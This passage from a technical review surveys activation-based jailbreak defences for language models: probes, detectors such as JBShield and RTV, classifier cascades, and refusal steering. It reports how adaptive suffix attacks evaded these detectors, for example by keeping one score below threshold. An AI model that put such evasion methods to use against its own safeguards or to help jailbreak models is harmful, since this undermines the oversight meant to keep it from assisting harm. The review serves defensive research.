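The similarity is high if the activation at that layer already favours refusal words. HiddenDetect adds up F_l over a range of layers (strictly, it takes the area under the curve) and flags the prompt if the total is above a threshold. Jiang and colleagues chose the range using six unsafe and six safe example prompts, keeping the layers where the gap between the two groups was wider than at the final layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, these were layers 16 to 29. The choice of layers mattered a lot. On one set of image-based jailbreaks,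 AUROC was 0.830 with the chosen layers, 0.640 with all layers and 0.502 without the chosen layers.

Average AUROC over four test sets was 0.922 for LLaVA, 0.903 for CogVLM and 0.826 for Qwen-VL. Scores were highest on MM-SafetyBench, the easiest comparison, where LLaVA reached 0.997. The unsafe examples included typed text and generated pictures, while the safe ones came from a general test of visual skills, so a detector could do well by responding to the type of image. LLaVA scored 0.868 on XSTest, a text-only set whose harmless questions are written to sound dangerous.

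HiddenDetect also measures refusal, which jailbreaks tend to suppress. Jiang and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts produced a weaker refusal signal that peaked in later layers, and that attacks succeeded more often when the signal peaked late. Reading the middle layers catches some of these prompts, but the researchers did not test an attack adapted to the detector.

### Two concepts at once

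*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) looks for two signals of a jailbreak in a model's activations. The "toxic concept" shows that the model still registers the harmful content, and the "jailbreak concept", activated by something else in the prompt, leads it to comply. JBShield flags a prompt only if both are active. An undisguised harmful request should activate only the toxic concept, and the model can refuse it without JBShield.

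To find the toxic direction, Zhang and colleagues paired 30 harmful prompts with 30 harmless ones at random and subtracted the last-token activations within each pair. They then used singular value decomposition to find the single direction that accounts for most of those differences. The jailbreak direction comes from 30 jailbreak prompts and 30 harmful ones in the same way. For each concept the detector uses the layer at which the two groups are least alike. A new prompt with activation h gets two scores:

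toxic score = cos(h − mean of harmless prompts, toxic direction)

jailbreak score = cos(h − mean of harmful prompts, jailbreak direction)

Each threshold maximises the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate on the calibration prompts. JBShield needs 90 prompts in all, including 30 examples of the type of attack it is meant to detect.

JBShield's average detection accuracy was 0.95 across nine attacks and five models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The lowest accuracy, 0.77, was for Llama-3-8B against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model writes fluent prompts. Another test suggests that the toxic concept doesn't always represent harm. Zhang and colleagues replaced the harmful request in each of 850 jailbreak prompts with a harmless one. JBShield correctly allowed 91 to 97% of these prompts on three of the models, but only 19% on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B, where the jailbreak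 text around the request apparently activated the toxic concept by itself.

JBShield can also add the toxic direction to the activations of a flagged prompt and subtract the jailbreak direction. This lowered average ASR from 61% to 2%. Zhang and colleagues tried three attacks adapted to their defence, with 50 prompts for each model. ASR was 0% on Llama-3-8B and at most 18% on any model.

### An attack adapted to JBShield

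In *Revisiting JBShield*, Kemal Derya and Berk Sunar obtained very different figures for Llama-3-8B. Their attacker had the model's weights and knew JBShield's directions and thresholds, but could only append a suffix to a harmful request. An attack counted as successful if JBShield did not flag the prompt and another language model judged the answer unsafe. Attacks succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five settings, and 53.4% of the time in the attacker's best setting. A similar attack that ignored the detector succeeded 1.0 to 6.1% of the time.

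These percentages leave out requests for which the search found no suffix. In the best setting, it found suffixes for 88 of 100 requests. The attacker succeeded on 53.4% of those 88, or 47% of all the requests.

The jailbreak score was above its threshold for every suffix, but the toxic score almost never was. JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores are above their thresholds, which reduces false alarms but lets an attacker evade detection by keeping just one score low. Derya and Sunar recalibrated JBShield with between 10 and 50 prompts of each kind and repeated the attack each time, and ASR ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%. With JBShield's intervention in place, ASR was 23.5% to 30.7% in the original five settings and up to 38.0% after recalibration.

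### Representation Trajectory Verification

The suffixes that got past JBShield had detectable effects elsewhere in the model. At layer 18, the prompts' similarity to the refusal direction was close to zero, between the typical values for harmless and harmful prompts. By layer 32, the last layer, it had moved toward the harmful values. For ordinary prompts, whether harmless or harmful, the similarity was more consistent from layer to layer. Derya and Sunar designed Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) to detect such inconsistencies.

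RTV computes the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32, for each of the last five tokens. These 15 numbers are the prompt's fingerprint. The detector uses Mahalanobis distance to measure how unusual the fingerprint is.

Ordinary distance treats all 15 numbers alike, even though some vary more than others and many rise and fall together. Mahalanobis distance corrects for both. For a fingerprint f and a group of prompts with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ (which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together), it is

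d = √( (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) )

Suppose a fingerprint had only two numbers, each with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and their correlation was 0.9. The fingerprints (0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance. But d is about 1.0 for the first, because both numbers are often a little high together in this group, and about 4.5 for the second, because one is almost never high while the other is low.

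Derya and Sunar calculated μ and Σ separately for 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, without using any jailbreaks. RTV's score is a prompt's distance to the nearer group, and the threshold is set so that 95% of the calibration prompts score below it. RTV therefore flags prompts that resemble neither group. It lets an undisguised harmful request through and relies on the model to refuse it.

On 164 of the prompts adapted to JBShield, RTV had an AUROC of 0.99. It caught all of them at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 81% at a rate of 1%. On nine standard attacks, with 50 prompts each, it caught every prompt from five attacks and 96% from another. It did worse on plain GCG suffixes (88%), on AutoDAN (72%), which evolves readable prompts, and on PAIR (58%). It also flagged 7% of a separate set of 100 harmless prompts, which is too high for most services with ordinary users.

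Derya and Sunar next attacked RTV with full knowledge of its fingerprint, calibration statistics and threshold. Their best attack succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and averaged 514.5 search steps per request, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield. The attacker still got harmful answers for about 95% of the prompts, but rarely produced a normal fingerprint as well.

They attribute this to a conflict between the attacker's two aims, arguing that suppressing refusal moves the similarities away from the harmless values that the prompt has to match. This is doubtful, since harmless prompts activate refusal the least, and the suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied lowered the refusal signal to about the harmless level. The signs in the data are also reversed. Harmless prompts have positive similarities to the refusal direction and harmful ones have negative similarities, but a direction computed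 as harmful minus harmless must give harmful prompts the higher average projection. Reversing the direction doesn't change Mahalanobis distance, so the detection results are unaffected, but the argument about conflicting aims depends on the sign. The attacker's difficulty may instead come from having to match 15 correlated numbers at once.

### What a high AUROC leaves out

AUROC is calculated from scores on a fixed set of prompts, but a real attacker chooses prompts after the defender has settled on a detector, and needs only one that works. If a detector catches 99% of the prompts from some attack and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of getting at least one through. An attacker who can see the score does better, because each attempt can build on the best one so far. JBShield could therefore have an accuracy of 0.98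 against ordinary GCG suffixes on Llama-3-8B and an adaptive ASR of 53.4% on the same model.

RTV's 7% is better evidence than its AUROC, but it is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Zhang and colleagues also got 0% in adaptive tests, but someone else later raised that figure with a stronger attack. The same two researchers designed both RTV and the attacks on it, capped each search at 600 steps and tested only Llama-3-8B, a model from 2024. Both adaptive attacks were suffix searches. An attacker who used fluent prompts might not need to adapt them, because RTV missed 42% of the fluent prompts from PAIR. Derya and Sunar note that other researchers had already evaded earlier activation detectors, including some that used Mahalanobis distance.

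### Whether probes read wording instead of harm

A detector can also fail without an attacker if it has learned how harmful prompts are usually worded. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes learn this wording. They trained probes on the last token's activation in seven chat models, using one harmful and one harmless dataset at a time. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but they recognised between 0 and 43.4% of the prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, two harmful datasets they had not been trained on.

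The researchers then trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts how often words and short phrases occur in each class and has no access to the model. Its accuracy on held-out prompts was between 0.84 and 1.00, and usually above 0.95, which is close to the probes' accuracy.

In another experiment, GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts to be harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on three models flagged 63 to 92% of these rewrites as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content in a different style, the probes classified 83 to 100% correctly. They also flagged 40 to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest. Yet when Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, they answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The models could evidently distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones,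 but the probes had not learned to use the information that made this possible.

These results are serious for anyone who trains a probe on standard datasets, but they don't show that every probe must depend on wording. The harmless training prompts came from general collections such as Alpaca, which contain few questions that sound dangerous. Wording was therefore enough to separate the two classes, and training didn't penalise the probe for relying on it. The naive Bayes result shows that vocabulary easily separates the datasets, but it doesn't prove that the probes used the same cues. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes reached an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931 on XSTest, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier, although their lead shrank on a second test set.

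A developer can make a probe less dependent on wording by also training it on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Google DeepMind did this when it built probes for its Gemini models.

### Probes in deployed systems

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included "hard negatives", harmless security questions that look like attacks, such as a question about how a well-known data breach happened. The researchers worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. Their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

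Long prompts caused the most trouble. A basic linear probe scores every token and averages the scores, so a short harmful request has little effect on the average in a long document. Suppose that 20 consecutive harmful tokens score 5 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 0.2, which is above a threshold of 0. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens it is −0.99. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected first processes each activation with a small neural network. It then takes a weighted average within every window of 10 tokens, using learned weights, and uses the highest average, which in this example would be 5 for both prompts.

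Taking a maximum can also cause false alarms on long harmless prompts, because they offer more chances for a high score. A variant that used only the highest-scoring token flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, while the selected probe flagged 1.2%. Training directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

The researchers compared the probes with Gemini models instructed to classify each prompt. The table gives error rates in percent. "Disguised attacks" are harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a story.

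| Classifier | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Hard negatives flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 1.05 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7 | 25.5 | 11.4 | 55.4 | 10.6 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 20.7 |
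| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 6.7 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 10.6 | 33.9 |

The selected probe flagged half as many hard negatives as Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it was evidently responding to more than alarming vocabulary. It also missed fewer long attacks and known jailbreaks, but it missed twice as many disguised attacks and flagged more than twice as many ordinary prompts. Kramár and colleagues combined all the test errors into one figure, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The probe's weighted error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Pro. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the classifier models, because it reuses activations that Gemini computes anyway.

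Even a 0.7% false-positive rate means 7,000 flags for every million harmless prompts. A cascade reduces this problem by accepting the probe's decision when its score is very high or very low and sending only the uncertain prompts to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Another version had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

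*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built to block questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange, and those it flags go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate fine-tuned language model. The linear probes can read several layers at once and follow the model's answer as well as the user's prompt. They update a harmfulness score at every token, so the system can stop an answer partway through. In training, the researchers average the scores over a sliding window of tokens so that a single odd token does not make a whole exchange look harmful.

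The company ran this system on production traffic in shadow mode, recording its decisions without acting on them. The system flagged 0.05% of the traffic, while the previous generation of the defence had refused 0.38%. The new system needed less than a fortieth of the computation used by a single classifier model that read every exchange, and an eighth of the computation used by a similar cascade without probes.

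Anthropic also paid people to attack the system. In more than 1,700 hours, no one found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. This is stronger evidence than a score on old attacks, because the participants could change their approach when the system blocked them. It doesn't prove that the system is robust, because participants in the paid programme had also found no universal jailbreak for the cascade without probes, while expert testers outside the programme found some after substantial effort with automated tools.

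The result also reflects the whole system, so it is hard to tell how much the probe contributed. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and fine-tuned classifiers seem to pick up partly different signals, so a prompt that gets past one may not get past the other. Anthropic's testers submitted queries, whereas the attacker in *Revisiting JBShield* had the model's weights and the detector's thresholds. Attackers have that access when someone publishes a model along with its detector, but not when a company keeps its weights private.

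## Steering a model toward refusal while it runs

Instead of blocking a suspicious prompt, a developer can add a refusal vector to the activations so that the model itself declines. Nearly all steering defences fit one formula:

h' = h + a(h)·v

Here v is the vector and a(h) is the strength of the push, which may depend on the activation h. If a(h) is the same for every prompt, this is ordinary activation addition. Most later work has tried to make a(h) large for jailbreaks and close to zero for everything else. (A developer can also write the push permanently into the weights, but then cannot vary it from prompt to prompt.)

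### Choosing the layer, tokens and strength

Arditi and colleagues added their vector at one layer and at every token. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) adds a separately computed vector at each of several layers, such as layers 15 to 20. These additions accumulate in the residual stream. If the six vectors pointed the same way and nothing in between cancelled them, adding each at length 0.5 would move the activation by 3. A strength that works at one layer can therefore be far too high across several.

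Steering strengths do not carry over between models either, because activations and vectors differ in length. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used a multiplier of 0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.14 for Gemma-2-9B. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) used 400 for the reasoning model GPT-OSS. At that strength GPT-OSS refused 53% of jailbreak prompts, but the matching test on harmless prompts failed a manual check, so it is unclear how much steering increased over-refusal.

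Researchers usually choose the steering strength by trial and error. *PatchBench* (2026) raised refusal on a validation set as far as possible without degrading the answers too much. The result depends on the prompts in that set. A strength chosen on plain harmful requests may be too low to stop jailbreaks, and one chosen without any harmless questions that sound alarming may be so high that the model refuses them.

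The effect of steering also depends on which tokens the vector is added to. Adding it to the prompt's tokens affects all the information the model later takes from the prompt. Adding it only to the first few tokens of the answer changes the model's activations at the point where it settles on refusing or complying, and interferes less with the rest of a long answer.

### Why a constant push causes over-refusal

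As a baseline, Sheng and colleagues added the refusal vector for every prompt. Llama-3.1-8B then refused all the jailbreak prompts from seven attacks, but the share of safe XSTest questions it answered fell from 92.4% to 4%. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 71.6% of those questions, but its score on the school maths test GSM8K fell from 96% to 1%, damage that a test of over-refusal alone would mostly have missed.

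Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) help to explain the result in *AdaSteer*. They measured each prompt's position along the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B. On their scale, zero is the average for harmful requests that the model obeys, and higher values are closer to refusal. For six of seven attacks, the successful jailbreak prompts averaged between −64 and −75. Three sets of harmless prompts averaged −41, −46 and −51, so on average they were closer to refusal than the jailbreaks from those six attacks. A constant push large enough to make the model refuse the jailbreaks will therefore probably make it refuse many harmless prompts too.

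A prompt's position along this direction does not fully determine whether the model refuses, since successful GCG prompts averaged −26 and the model still answered them. Position is therefore a poor guide to which prompts should be steered toward refusal.

### Steering only when a condition is met

Lee and colleagues introduced conditional activation steering (CAST), which uses a second vector, the condition vector c, to determine whether to add the refusal vector v.

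To find v, they combined each of 100 everyday instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and 100 of compliant answers, which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. They averaged the activations over the words of each opening and used principal component analysis to find the direction in which the two groups differed most. To find c, they compared 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with randomly chosen harmless instructions, averaging over all the tokens of each prompt.

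While the model runs, CAST compares the activation h with its own projection onto c:

s = cos(h, proj_c h)

h' = h + f(s)·α·v, where f(s) = 1 if s > θ and 0 otherwise

The projection is the part of h that lies along c, so s equals |h·c| / (|h| |c|), the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. For h = (4, 2) and c = (0.6, 0.8), s is 4 / 4.47, or 0.89. In practice, Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a tanh function, which limits large entries. Because s ignores the sign, harmful prompts can score either higher or lower than harmless ones, so a grid search chooses the direction of the comparison as well as the layer and the threshold θ. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, the gate opened when s at layer 7 was below 0.048.

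With CAST, Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of harmful prompts, up from 19.3%, while its refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. Qwen 1.5's refusals rose from 45.8% to 90.7% on harmful prompts and from 0 to 2.2% on harmless ones. The harmful prompts were plain requests, so these results do not show how well CAST works against jailbreaks.

The gate's detection errors limit the defence. If it misses 30% of jailbreaks and the unsteered model complies with 80% of those, ASR is at least 24%, however strong the steering is. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which uses the published code for CAST, notes that the code checks the condition only while the model reads the prompt. Harm that becomes apparent only in the answer would therefore not trigger steering.

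Other researchers' tests of CAST found errors of both kinds. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), the gate often stayed shut, so CAST did little to reduce toxic text, especially in Gemma 2 2B. Sheng and colleagues found that models with CAST solved none of the maths problems, and think the gate mistook the problems for harmful prompts. Both teams were promoting rival methods, and results for CAST vary a great deal with the set-up. Against the role-play jailbreak AIM on Gemma-2-9B, CAST stopped 91% of prompts in *AlphaSteer* and 8% in *AdaSteer*, even though the two papers share three authors.

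### Setting the strength for each prompt

AdaSteer replaces the on-off gate with a strength that varies continuously. It uses two differences in means. The first, d_R, is the mean activation for harmful requests that the model refuses minus the mean μ for harmful requests that it obeys. The second, d_H, is the mean for harmless requests that the model answers minus μ. The model complies with both groups in the second comparison, so d_H should mostly reflect harm and not refusal. (The paper calls d_H the harmfulness direction, although it points toward harmless prompts.)

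For a new prompt, the method first measures the position along each direction:

p_R = (h − μ)·d_R and p_H = (h − μ)·d_H

It then computes two strengths and steers:

λ_r = w_r p_R + b_r and λ_c = w_c p_H + b_c

h' = h + λ_r d_R + λ_c v_H, where v_H = d_R (d_R·d_H)

Zhao, Guo and colleagues fitted w_r and b_r using harmful requests that the model obeyed, recording how strongly they had to steer the model before it refused each one. They fitted w_c and b_c using harmless requests that the model refused, recording how much steering toward compliance each one needed. They then adjusted the values on a small set of jailbreaks separate from the test prompts.

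AdaSteer's formula makes v_H a multiple of d_R, so the method moves the activation along only one line, by a total of λ_r + λ_c(d_R·d_H). The harm measurement affects only how far the activation moves along that line. In Llama-3.1-8B, λ_r averaged 0.22 and λ_c averaged 0.03 for successful jailbreaks generated by the AutoDAN attack. For XSTest's safe questions, λ_r averaged 0.08 and λ_c averaged 0.32, so the push toward compliance largely offset the push toward refusal.

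AdaSteer cut the average attack success rate across seven attacks from 55% to 8% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 59% to 8% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 70% to 14% on Gemma-2-9B. The share of harmless but alarming questions that the models answered rose from 94% to 98% on Llama and from 86% to 93% on Gemma, but fell from 95% to 91% on Qwen. Without the second term, which uses the harm measurement, Llama answered only 74% of these questions, while its resistance to jailbreaks hardly changed. On AlpacaEval, which compares the quality of general answers with the unsteered model's, AdaSteer scored between 48% and 50%, where 50% means no loss. The main results don't include a maths test, although maths suffered most in some of Sheng and colleagues' comparisons.

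### Leaving harmless activations almost unchanged

AlphaSteer multiplies the activation by a learned matrix Δ and adds the result:

h' = h + λΔh

The aim is for Δh to be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones. Sheng and colleagues build Δ in three steps:

1. They collect last-token activations for many harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix H_b, and compute the eigenvectors of H_b H_bᵀ. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues are directions in which harmless activations have almost no component.
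2. They put those eigenvectors, typically 60% of the total, into a matrix U and compute P = UUᵀ. Multiplying an activation by P removes the parts that harmless prompts normally use.
3. They set Δ = MP and choose M by regularised least squares, so that MPh is as close as possible to r for a set of harmful prompts.

Suppose, for example, that harmless activations all lie on the horizontal axis, at points such as (3, 0) and (5, 0). P then turns any activation (x, y) into (0, y). If the harmful training prompts all have y = 2, then, ignoring regularisation, the fit gives an activation at (3, 2) the full vector r, a disguised request at (3, 0.5) a quarter of r, and a harmless activation at (5, 0) nothing.

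The target for every harmful prompt is the same vector r, so the least-squares solution always gives Δh = (w·h)r for some fixed vector w. The large matrix therefore acts as a linear probe without a threshold, and a prompt with w·h near zero receives almost no steering.

Sheng and colleagues compared AlphaSteer with a constant push and with CAST on the same prompts. In the table, ASR is 100 minus their average defence success rate over seven attacks. The other columns show the percentages of XSTest's safe questions answered, GSM8K problems solved and AlpacaEval comparisons won.

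| Model | Steering | ASR | XSTest answered | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 52.0 | 92.4 | 81 | 50.0 |
| | Constant | 0.0 | 4.0 | 65 | 10.4 |
| | CAST | 19.4 | 90.0 | 0 | 31.1 |
| | AlphaSteer | 8.1 | 91.2 | 84 | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 79.4 | 97.2 | 96 | 50.0 |
| | Constant | 0.0 | 71.6 | 1 | 4.5 |
| | CAST | 32.7 | 93.6 | 0 | 26.9 |
| | AlphaSteer | 2.7 | 95.6 | 95 | 48.1 |
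| Gemma-2-9B | None | 75.3 | 82.0 | 79 | 50.0 |
| | Constant | 0.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| | CAST | 27.0 | 76.4 | 0 | 24.7 |
| | AlphaSteer | 1.8 | 79.2 | 79 | 48.5 |

AlphaSteer kept most of the protection that the constant push provided and lost very little on the other tests. Its weakest result was on Llama against requests written in cipher, 37% of which still succeeded. These figures can't be compared with AdaSteer's because the two papers used different sets of attacks. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test larger models or reasoning models.

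### Steering with sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features chosen from a large dictionary. Some features correspond to recognisable topics or behaviours. If feature i has strength f_i and direction d_i, then

h = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + error

Clamping feature j means fixing its strength at a value c and leaving the rest alone, which gives

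h' = h + (c − f_j) d_j

Clamping sets the feature to the same value c on every prompt, unlike ordinary addition, which increases it by the same amount. If a refusal feature is inactive on a harmless prompt, clamping raises it by the full c, even though harmless prompts have the least need for steering toward refusal. A harmful request that already activates the feature gets a smaller push.

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Their autoencoder had 24,576 features and read the residual stream after layer 6. They looked for features that were active while the model refused one request for instructions on making a Molotov cocktail, and found fewer than 100 candidates. After testing how clamping affected 250 further prompts, they chose one feature and clamped its activation at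 10 or 12.

They measured how often models refused single prompts from WildGuard, a set that includes adversarial prompts, and resisted Crescendo, an attack that builds up to a harmful request over several turns. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Harmful prompts refused | Crescendo ASR | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 55.9 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
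| Safety system prompt | 69.5 | 29.4 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Clamped at 10 | 90.7 | 42.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Clamped at 12 | 96.0 | 32.6 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

The stronger clamp made the model refuse nearly all harmful prompts, but also two thirds of harmless ones, and it more than halved the maths score. Accuracy fell because the model gave more wrong answers, since it did not refuse any of the benchmark questions. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, it chose option C disproportionately often. Against Crescendo, a system prompt did slightly better than the stronger clamp with almost no loss of general ability, but the prompt also made the model refuse 55% of XSTest's safe questions.

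The damage seems to come more from the method than from refusal itself. When O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead, accuracy fell even further on some tests. In Llama 3.1 8B, clamping a refusal feature raised refusals of harmful prompts from 60% to 80% and lowered GSM8K accuracy from 79% to 61%. The researchers used their own autoencoders for both models, and the one for Phi-3 was fairly small. Larger ones might separate refusal from other abilities more cleanly.

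### Refusal Activation Steering

*Always Refuse* (Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026), a two-page student abstract, describes a simpler method called Refusal Activation Steering. The method computes a difference-in-means vector from about 3,900 safe and 3,900 unsafe prompts and adds it to Llama 3.1 8B at layer 20, only while the model generates the first few tokens of its answer.

On 2,210 prompts from the WildJailbreak benchmark, the refusal rate rose from 41.3% to 62.8% and ASR fell from 51.9% to 31.3%, so nearly a third of the prompts still succeeded. The abstract reports these as relative changes, a 52% improvement in refusals and a 40% reduction in ASR. A system prompt asking the model to act responsibly lowered ASR only to 47.3%.

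With this many prompts, sampling error is only about 2 percentage points, so the improvement on this benchmark is real. The evidence on over-refusal is much weaker. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 5.2% to 7.1%, but there were only 210 such prompts, so the difference is about four answers. The study did not test knowledge or maths. The abstract also omits the strength of the push and the number of tokens steered. Its printed formula subtracts the unsafe mean from the safe one, which is the reverse of the usual refusal direction. The study shows that a brief push can help one model on one fixed set of prompts, so the method is worth testing more widely.

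### Few tests under adaptive attack

The main evaluations of CAST, AdaSteer, AlphaSteer and Refusal Activation Steering include no attack designed around the steering. The "adaptive" in AdaSteer's full name refers to its varying steering strength. Crescendo is closer to such an attack because the attacker can respond to the steered model's answers, but it does not exploit knowledge of the clamped feature.

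Derya and Sunar's adaptive attack on JBShield, which also steers the prompts it flags, succeeded more often than tests by JBShield's designers had suggested. The newer methods have not faced a comparable attack, so their low attack success rates may also be optimistic. CAST, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer all measure the prompt's activations to decide how strongly to steer, and an attacker who can keep that measurement low will face something close to the unsteered model. Steering every prompt equally avoids this weakness but is impractical because the model then refuses too many harmless requests. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, warn that tuning a defence on known jailbreaks, as AdaSteer's designers did, may not protect against new ones.

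### When steering weakens safety by accident

Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, and the vectors they use can make jailbreaks easier. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-14B, the self-awareness vector raised ASR on plain harmful requests from 4% to 42%. Combined with a simple jailbreak template, it raised ASR to 80%.

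That case is extreme. Without a jailbreak, the vectors typically changed ASR by less than 15 percentage points. With a jailbreak, vectors for some traits often raised it by more than 30 points, while other vectors made the models safer. The meaning of a trait predicted its vector's effect poorly. For example, a vector for coordinating with other AI systems lowered ASR.

The vector's angle to the refusal direction was a much better guide. For each vector, Li and colleagues measured how fast ASR rose with the steering strength m:

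slope = (ASR at m = 1.5 − ASR at m = −1.5) / 3

Under one type of jailbreak, the correlation between this slope and the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. The jailbreak became more successful with vectors that pointed away from refusal and less successful with those that pointed toward it. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, there was no clear relationship.

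To test whether the overlap caused the harm, the researchers removed it from each vector before steering:

v' = v − (v·r)r, where r is the refusal direction with length 1

This reduced the average change in ASR by only about 15 to 25% in the five larger models. Overlap with the refusal direction predicts which vectors are dangerous but directly explains only a modest part of the danger. The rest may come from other refusal directions, like those Wollschläger and colleagues found, or from later layers that convert the remaining vector into a change along r.

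Vectors meant to reduce over-refusal carry a more obvious risk of making jailbreaks more effective. Goyal and Daumé used five methods to make four models more willing to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous. They designed the interventions to preserve refusal of harmful requests, and mostly succeeded when those requests were undisguised. They then put 25 jailbreak prefixes in front of 100 harmful requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the safety score for these prompts fell from 0.55 without steering to between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the method. It also fell in the other three models, by 0.05 to 0.18.

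In a plot of the activations, harmful requests with a jailbreak prefix lay close to ordinary harmless ones, which may be why a push toward answering harmless questions also helped the disguised requests. The researchers had chosen each method's strength by comparing compliance on harmless prompts that sound alarming with compliance on plainly harmful ones, which did not reveal the problem. AdaSteer also pushes some prompts toward compliance, so it could similarly help a jailbreak that looks harmless along AdaSteer's harm direction.

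### Removing the harmful part of a vector

In August 2026, Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, proposed learning which part of a steering vector damages safety instead of assuming that it is the refusal direction. Their method is also called CAST, for "constrained ablation for safe steering", but has nothing to do with Lee and colleagues' gate. It removes a learned direction u, of length 1, from the vector:

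v* = v − (v·u)u

It then rescales v* to the original length. To find u, the method minimises

L_safety + λ_e(L_effect − ε_e) + λ_f(L_refusal − ε_f)

L_safety measures how much steering lowers the probability of refusal words on harmful prompts. L_effect measures how much the corrected vector's effect differs from the original's, and L_refusal measures any rise in refusal words on harmless prompts. The constants ε_e and ε_f set the limits on these two side effects. During training, λ_e or λ_f increases whenever the corresponding side effect exceeds its limit, so the search cannot improve safety by making the model refuse everything.

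Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, using plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the average ASR in percent, with the worst single combination of vector and attack in brackets.

| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 (43.5) | 9.0 (20.6) | 1.5 (4.7) |
| Original | 35.0 (63.5) | 26.8 (59.5) | 12.5 (51.2) |
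| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 (61.4) | 18.8 (35.9) | 10.8 (51.4) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 (29.5) | 7.5 (20.3) | 2.3 (8.3) |

Removing the learned direction brought the attack success rate back to about the unsteered level or below. The vectors kept 88% of their intended effect on average in Qwen2.5-14B, and their effect grew slightly in the other two models. Refusals of XSTest's safe questions rose by at most 3.2 percentage points over the unsteered model.

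For the corrigibility vector on Llama, dropping both limits on side effects produced the lowest ASR but raised false refusals by 50 points. The researchers trained u on plain requests and three fixed jailbreak templates, and it also helped against GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, which they had held back for testing. They did not report an attack designed against the corrected vector.

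## Training or editing weights so that refusal is harder to suppress

A steering vector protects a model only while the software running the model adds it, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave that step out. A developer can instead put the defence in the weights, either by editing them with a formula or by training the model to refuse even when its usual refusal signal is missing.

### Writing a direction into a matrix

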